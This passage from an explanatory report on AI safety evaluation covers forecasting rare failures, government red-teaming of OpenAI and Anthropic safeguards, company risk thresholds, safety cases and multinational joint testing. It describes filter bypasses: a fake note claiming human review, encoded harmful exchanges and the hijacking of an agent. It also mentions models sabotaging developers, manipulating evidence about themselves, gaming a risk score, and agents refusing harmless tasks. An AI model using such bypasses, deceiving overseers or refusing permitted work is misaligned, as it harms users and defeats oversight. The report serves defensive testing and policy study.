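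The extrapolated forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some of the others missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. Extrapolation gave too low an estimate in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. Extrapolation also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

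A model can give dangerous help in many ways, so a single fixed sentence is a poor substitute for all of them. When the researchers instead sampled whole answers from a smaller Claude model, 75 percent of their predictions about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct. They never checked a forecast against a deployment with billions of queries. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

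#### Later tests of the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public chat collection. It measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

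They trace the errors to several causes. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the scores curve away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most worrying cause for extreme risks is a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million produces a dangerous answer, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A formula that uses only the common prompts cannot predict what the model will do with the rare ones.

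Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. They tried this in a game where users attempt to extract a password and the test usually misses the most effective attacks. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

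Angell and colleagues worked on the inputs to the forecast. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions would give that answer. A harmful answer that the original is 10,000 times less likely to give than the unsafe version counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires the model's weights.

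They then used estimates for 30 percent of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the questions at random, so rewordings of the same question could end up in both groups.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that samples from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. While the model is still writing, the method shifts effort towards the unfinished answers that look most informative about the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate single rare events, and its estimates could also be used in the forecast of Jones and colleagues. Better estimates for each query would make the line more accurate but wouldn't supply the missing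 kinds of query.

### Average scores and consistency

A model with a high average score can still fail often in repeated use or a long conversation. If a model answers correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting 100 answers in a row right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five could solve every family if one success in four was enough, so they nearly always had the ability.

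These figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 180.

Agents have a similar problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in a set of research and customer-service tasks. They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Consistency remained low even in recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Five runs can show that an agent is erratic, but not that it rarely fails.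 If an agent succeeds all five times, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 45 percent.

Consistency matters less when testing for a dangerous capability, where one success may be enough, than when testing a safeguard, which has to work every time. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time could have a high average even if it causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

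### Measurement and argument

One transcript is enough to prove that a model can fail in a particular way. With enough trials, testers can measure how often it fails on the kinds of input they sampled, down to about one in 200,000 messages in OpenAI's replays. Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolations because they had the larger set of queries. But a forecast for billions of queries depends on the same trend continuing, which nobody can check before release.

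To estimate how often rarer and more severe failures will happen, developers have to supplement test results with an argument. Suppose a model has two filters, and each blocks all 3,000 attacks in a test. The upper bound on each filter's failure rate is then one in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million after only 6,000 trials, but this is valid only if the filters fail independently. If the same disguised request gets past both, the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

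Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Engineers instead combine measured failure rates for parts with an analysis of how those parts could fail together. A large AI model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, so this approach works better for the filters and monitoring around the model than for the model itself.

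Loss of control is even harder to measure. A model that would sabotage its developer only when it had a real chance of success might behave well in millions of ordinary trials, because none of them offered that chance. Testers can create such opportunities artificially, but they can only argue that the model would treat a real one the same way. Any estimate of how often a dangerous answer would lead to a catastrophe also relies on argument rather than measurement, because it depends on who receives the answer, whether they act on it and what else stops them.

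A foreign authority can repeat the 6,000 filter trials with little effort. It also needs the developer's evidence that the two filters don't share a weakness before it accepts the one-in-a-million figure.

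## How a test result leads a developer to act

If testers find a disguised request that gets past both filters, the developer needs the request itself, the settings under which it worked, and some idea of what an attacker could do with it. A failure rate alone won't help the developer repair the filters. After the developer changes something, the testers need to attack again, because the repair may block one wording of the request but not another.

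### From finding to retest

In July 2025, CAISI's staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way, but they got past those protections by hijacking the agent. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

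If CAISI had reported the flaws before finding a way to exploit them, OpenAI might reasonably have treated them as minor. The working attack showed how serious they were and gave the engineers a way to test their fix. OpenAI doesn't describe a retest.

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer and included many retests. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on almost any forbidden request. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, along with models that had some protections removed and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

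AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules, and some to further training of the filters. AISI also found configuration mistakes in the product that let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before getting that far, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

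AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Outsiders can't tell how much stronger, because OpenAI's account doesn't include how many hours or attempts an attack took before and after the repairs. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credited the centre's research with concrete security improvements. Both NIST and AISI referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks on its "constitutional classifiers", filters that look for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The government testers found that they could bypass the filters entirely with a note falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters didn't recognise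 them. Anthropic could have blocked that code, but it decided that the same weakness would let many other codes through, so it restructured the whole safeguard system.

A tester who repeats only the original attack can't distinguish these two kinds of repair, since both would stop it. A useful retest also includes variations the developer hasn't seen, and legitimate questions, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. The testers should keep the model and other settings the same so they can tell whether the repair made the difference. In its November 2026 paper on safety tests, which Business Standard describes, Anthropic similarly distinguishes between observing how a model behaves and testing whether a particular change altered its behaviour.

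A report of a finding should also state what help the tester had. Anthropic let the government teams see its filters' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close each attempt had come. OpenAI points out that some of the flaws AISI found would have been much harder for an attacker to find without such access. That difficulty makes a flaw less severe, though perhaps not for long if the attacker is patient.

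### What a developer can change

Filters are usually the quickest to change, because the developer can update them without retraining the model. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it may alter other behaviour, and testers may have to repeat evaluations that the earlier version passed. Access rules determine which users get which abilities. For instance, Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its filters, because a biologist may need an answer that the company would refuse to an unvetted user.

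If someone stole the weights, the refusal training would be the only one of these measures still in place, and the thief could train the refusals away. Developers therefore also protect the weights. If these measures aren't enough, they can limit the release to approved partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or delay it.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

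The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next. Without the removal it would have risen by 57.5, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The rest probably came from general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, since a model that knows how software works can work out a good deal about how to attack it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep those general skills.

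The effect on real attackers depends on what the model lost. If the 9.5-point drop came partly from steps at which attackers now fail, the removal may have done more good than one would infer from the score. If the model mostly lost facts that anyone can look up, an attacker could paste them into the request.

The measure makes more sense for an open-weight model than it would for a closed one. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). After that it couldn't filter what people asked their own copies or ban anyone from using them, but every copy still lacked the removed material. Someone with the weights could train the model on that material again. To find out how much protection the removal gives, testers would have to try this and measure how much data and computing it takes. They would also need to know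 what score counts as too dangerous, which they can't work out from a fall from 90.5 to 81.

### Thresholds in three company frameworks

The largest developers set out risk thresholds in published policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed. A separate document, OpenAI (2026), explains how the company's practices fit legal duties in California and the EU.

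A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety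 organisations test the model.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further steps. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff were expected to stop any activity that triggered the new monitoring system's most serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

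OpenAI also cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, as a reason for slowing down. The test result did not keep Astra from the public for long. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, just after its release. But the evaluation did have costly consequences within days, while the company could still change how it trained and tested the model.

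More test runs wouldn't settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold, because the disagreement is over what the words in the definition mean. AISI's Zero Energy range comes close to what the second part of that definition describes, and Astra solved it in every run. Someone could take this as enough to show that Astra crossed the threshold, but a critic could object that the range lacked defenders and had a configuration mistake, or that the attacks weren't "novel".

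OpenAI avoided the dispute by acting when it couldn't rule the capability out. This approach suits capability tests, which give only a lower bound on what a model can do. But as models saturate the tests, a developer may soon be unable to rule out any capability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the lower thresholds vague as well. The High threshold for biology and chemistry does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "automating" attacks, although a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything.

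#### Anthropic and the pace of AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes a numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, or if the company expected it to, provided that automation was plausibly a substantial cause and progress seemed likely to accelerate further if the trend continued.

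Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing had together made AI nine times as effective each year, the threshold would be a gain of about 81 times in one year. Anthropic compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, close to the policy's threshold of a doubling. The confidence interval includes two, so progress could be on either side of the threshold. METR may also have used a different baseline from the policy's. A numerical threshold makes it possible to say exactly what evidence is missing, but this estimate is too imprecise to show whether the threshold has been met.

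In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold.

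#### Google DeepMind and expected harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first cyber level when it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability, added up over possible attacks. A test can help estimate how much better attackers would perform with the model, but it can't measure how many people would try, whom they would attack, or how well the victims would recover.

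This threshold is closer than OpenAI's to what a government cares about, because a capability matters only if somebody is likely to do harm with it, but it also leaves more to judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments combine a systematic search for risks, a comprehensive analysis of capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers this an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

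A foreign authority would have trouble translating one company's result into another's terms. The same model could be below Google DeepMind's threshold because few attackers would use it, but above OpenAI's because of its capabilities.

### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

When a model may have crossed a threshold, a developer that wants to go ahead has to argue that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power put such arguments into a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. To make one, the developer divides a main claim into smaller claims, presents evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it.

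Anthropic's policy asks for something similar under the name of a "strong argument". Suppose that a model could help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. A developer might divide this into four claims:

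1. The filters block requests for help with the difficult steps. The evidence is that hired experts failed to get past them.
2. The company detects and bans people who keep trying before they succeed. The evidence is a set of simulated attacks.
3. Small groups can't steal the weights. The evidence is a series of attempted break-ins by security specialists.
4. There is no other way to get the same help from the model. The evidence is mostly that nobody has thought of one.

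The argument fails if any of these claims is false. A reviewer who is 90 percent confident in each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 66 percent confident in all four. This matters most when a developer claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, a calculated risk of one in a million is weak evidence of the real risk.

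The last claim is often the weakest. In traditional engineering, designers specify what each part should do and can work through the ways it might fail. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training it, and sometimes only after people have begun using it. A safety case can therefore omit a danger even when everyone was careful. It can also go out of date, for example when a hospital or government department builds a product on a company's model and the company changes the model after the assessment.

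Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability have all the weaknesses of capability tests. Arguments that a model adds little risk beyond that of existing models have a different weakness, which is that nobody may ever have shown the existing models were safe. If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing even though each small increase looks acceptable. Anthropic allows such arguments but says it will acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. If a comparison with other models plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve.

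A model may help produce the evidence about itself. Anthropic's policy says that AI systems able to automate research could be doing much of the risk analysis and might be good at deception. It recommends that reviewers then consider whether an AI system has manipulated key evidence. It would be difficult to use other AI systems trained in the same way to check this.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy normally decide whether the argument is good enough. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check safety cases and keep the approved versions in a shared registry. A reviewer in another country could then object to a particular claim and ask for better evidence, which is more useful to both sides than rejecting a company's whole conclusion.

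### What a usable report contains

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, that testers should start from the decision their work will inform. They should know who will make that decision and which results would change the next step. They can then begin with a quick test that needs few resources and look more closely if they find something.

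If a developer will add a biology filter whatever an expensive question set shows, its testers would do better to spend their time trying to get past the filter. But a foreign government may face a different decision, such as whether hospitals should prepare for biological attacks. It can use the developer's result only if the report includes more than the developer needed for its own decision.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default. A report should state the evaluation's purpose, how the testers measured and scored performance, which version and settings of the model they used, how uncertain the results are, and how far readers can generalise from them. It should also disclose the testers' relationship with the developer.

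STREAM is a more detailed checklist for question-set tests in biology and chemistry. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covers six subjects:

- the threat the test relates to, and which results would suggest or exclude a dangerous capability
- the number and type of questions, and how the testers marked the answers
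- the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the performance of people or another suitable comparison
- the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

The last two points are unusual and especially useful. For example, a developer might commit in advance to dropping its conclusion that a model gives novices little help if a laboratory trial finds that twice as many novices succeed with the model as without it. Readers could then tell whether a later result should change the decision. Knowing how much time was allowed for interpreting the results helps readers judge whether anyone could have acted on a bad one.

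Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. None of the three gave an example question, fully described the elicitation or stated concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Detail also varied within a report. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but 8 of 22 for another.

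These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and on that o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version had apparently stopped distinguishing between the models, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in a dangerous field.

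Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though in one comparison the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't make clear whether they asked for simple facts or complicated plans, which would greatly change what a high score meant.

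STREAM assesses the report and not the test, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a bad test. The Canadian institute warns that rigid templates can encourage developers to game them. These are reasons not to treat a completed checklist as approval, but readers need the information in it to criticise a test.

#### What to withhold

Publishing everything about a test would give attackers instructions and contaminate the test questions. The Canadian institute therefore recommends reporting results in different versions for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes can get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the problem. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, proposes a similar division for biology. It puts the main findings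 and study limitations in a public tier, full threat models in a tier for trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a private tier.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers make the public version more credible by showing the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Readers in a third country would still have to trust that body, but they would no longer depend on the developer alone. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risks, has sometimes gone further and published its own reports on models it tested before release.

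### Late results and commercial pressure

Even a good test report is of little use if it arrives after the developer has decided whether to release the model. CAISI found a working attack on ChatGPT Agent while testing the released product, so users were exposed until OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI would reply that continuing cooperation finds more problems than a single test before launch, and AISI's months of work support this. That is a good reason to test after release as well as before, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model if testers find a problem after its release.

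Developers have also rushed their own tests. In a 2024 review of how it had followed its policy, Anthropic reported that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Its most recent evaluations had also finished three days after the required three-month interval. The company said there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and that the extra days had improved the results. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to hurry. At the pace METR now measures, the length of tasks that models can complete would more than triple in that time.

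Anthropic's current policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Outside review may still come too late. Anthropic sends reviewers a report within a week of submitting it to its board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive may already have approved the report and the plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's review.

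McCaslin and colleagues blame much of the haste on commercial schedules. Competition also affects what developers promise to do about a bad result. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out by itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened.

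The change removes some of the pressure that such policies were meant to create. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. If a company had publicly said that training a stronger model without certain protections was unsafe, it would have to build those protections first. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

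GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* partly accepts the company's case. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's pause in August is evidence that a company will sometimes accept delay and expense because of a test result. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what evidence it needed to resume, and how much of that evidence to publish.

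Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for one. In the longer term, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. If governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that a developer can't take a weak argument to the least demanding country.

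## What happens when several governments test the same model

Governments can hold developers to a common standard of evidence only if their testers get similar results from the same model. The network now called NAAIMES has run three joint exercises to see how closely its members' results match. It focused more on the reasons for any differences than on the scores themselves. The United States took part only in the pilot.

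| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Languages | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Three public test sets | Automatic |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | One AI judge, then people |
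| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed, one closed and one open-weight | 9 | 156 per language | Two AI judges and people |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open-weight models | Not varied | 119 challenges, 10 attempts each | Automatic |

Canada and Kenya also took part in the last two exercises, as did every other country or body named in the table except the United States. Their institutes translated prompts, graded answers or analysed the results.

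### An arithmetic test in three countries

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot. The three teams gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K and a reading test called SQuAD2.0, in which some questions have no answer. They knew both tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to practise working together.

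For the arithmetic, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. The British score was 94.8 percent, which still differed from the American score by more than the two teams' reported margins of error.

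On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team spent more time on the prompt, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason first, and the model scored 82.7. If a law had set a threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American team's test.

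None of these reading scores is a mistake, so debugging can't remove the differences between them. Testers have to agree beforehand whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. The network suggested registering methods before a test and reporting the range of scores across different prompts.

Only the American team ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave it worked examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap. The network concluded that it needed native speakers.

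### The same questions in ten languages

For the multilingual exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The jailbreaking prompts tried to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by revealing a password. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones.

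Some differences were much larger than these averages suggest. In Japan's run, jailbreaking prompts succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. The Korean institute found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. On privacy, however, English was worse than the best non-English language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. A foreign authority therefore couldn't predict the safety score in its own language by subtracting a standard amount from the English score.

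Japan's figure implies that the model resisted about 36 percent of the Japanese attacks. In Singapore's run, which people graded, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to about 50 percent of these prompts in Japanese. Japan hosted the models slightly differently and appears to have graded its run automatically, and either difference could explain the gap.

Models also often answered in a language other than the one being tested. One model answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. In a Cantonese test, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and 42 percent entirely in Mandarin. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that the model's Cantonese answers are safe.

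A model can also appear safe because it misunderstands the question. In one French prompt, the model was told to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, and an attacker asked it to decode a hidden question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model mistook the question for one about the largest country in the world, and its answer counted as acceptable. A more capable model might have decoded the question correctly and failed by answering it.

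Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". Other prompts depended on local law. One asked the model to reproduce a poem by T. S. Eliot, to test whether it respected copyright, but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese grader was working. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the model's answers, and the rest presumably came from the graders.

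### Agents that need tools

Testing agents requires translating tools as well as questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. If translators changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. A simulated version of GitHub, the code-sharing site, didn't accept some of the real site's search commands, so agents made errors when they used those commands.

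The closed model's pass rates averaged 46 percent and ranged from about 33 to 57 percent across languages. The open-weight model's pass rates averaged 23 percent and ranged from about 14 to 35 percent. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so chance could move a pass rate of 46 percent by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the closed model's best and worst languages is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps may be.

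The definition of a pass also makes these rates hard to interpret. An agent given an openly malicious request passed only if it refused outright. If the request was harmless but a file contained a malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore that instruction and would fail if it refused the whole job. On some harmless but ambiguous tasks, it also failed if it couldn't use the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English, so the scores partly measure competence. Two countries that used different proportions of these tasks could report different pass rates even if the agent behaved identically. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate rate for each kind of task.

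### Automatic graders and human graders

In the multilingual exercise, the AI judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The rates were between 6 and 9 percent for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5 percent or less for the other four languages. Japan's detailed results show why a government should look beyond the disagreement rate, even if it might accept a grader that disagrees with people one time in ten.

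| 400 Japanese answers per model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, also unacceptable according to the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable according to people but not to the AI judge | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. It would have rated 90 percent of Model 1's answers acceptable, while people rated 80 percent acceptable. Because most answers were acceptable, the judge could agree with people about 90 percent of the time and still miss many of the unacceptable ones.

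Across the languages, disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as enough. In one French case, the model repeated a secret password while claiming it couldn't reveal it, and the judge recorded a successful defence.

Human graders also disagreed with one another. Four Korean reviewers often reached different verdicts, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. A French grader and an English grader read similar instructions for disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought them detailed enough to be useful. The human graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with the judge more often.

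For the agent exercise, Singapore put the AI judges' verdicts on a separate sheet. One judge disagreed with human graders 15 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was higher than in the earlier exercise, but the tasks and models had changed too, so the separate sheet may not explain the increase. An agent's work is also harder to grade than a single answer. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which people marked as a failure and some judges marked as a pass.

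The two automatic judges were usually more lenient than human graders, but both were stricter for Mandarin. A country that relied on another's automatic grades would therefore need a sample of human grades in each language.

### Changing one setting at a time

In the hacking exercise, the British, European and Australian teams began with the same set-up and each changed different parts of it, which isolated the effects of individual settings. They used two public sets of challenges, Cybench (40 challenges) and InterCode (79), in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. The results below are for InterCode.

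| Change or fault | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Score fell by about 39% | Little effect |
| Adding instructions to reason at length | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Adding step-by-step instructions and a worked example | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Removing the tool for running Python programs | About a 13-fold increase in tokens | About a 120-fold increase in tokens |
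| Failed attempts with signs of a fault in the test computer | 13% | 40% |

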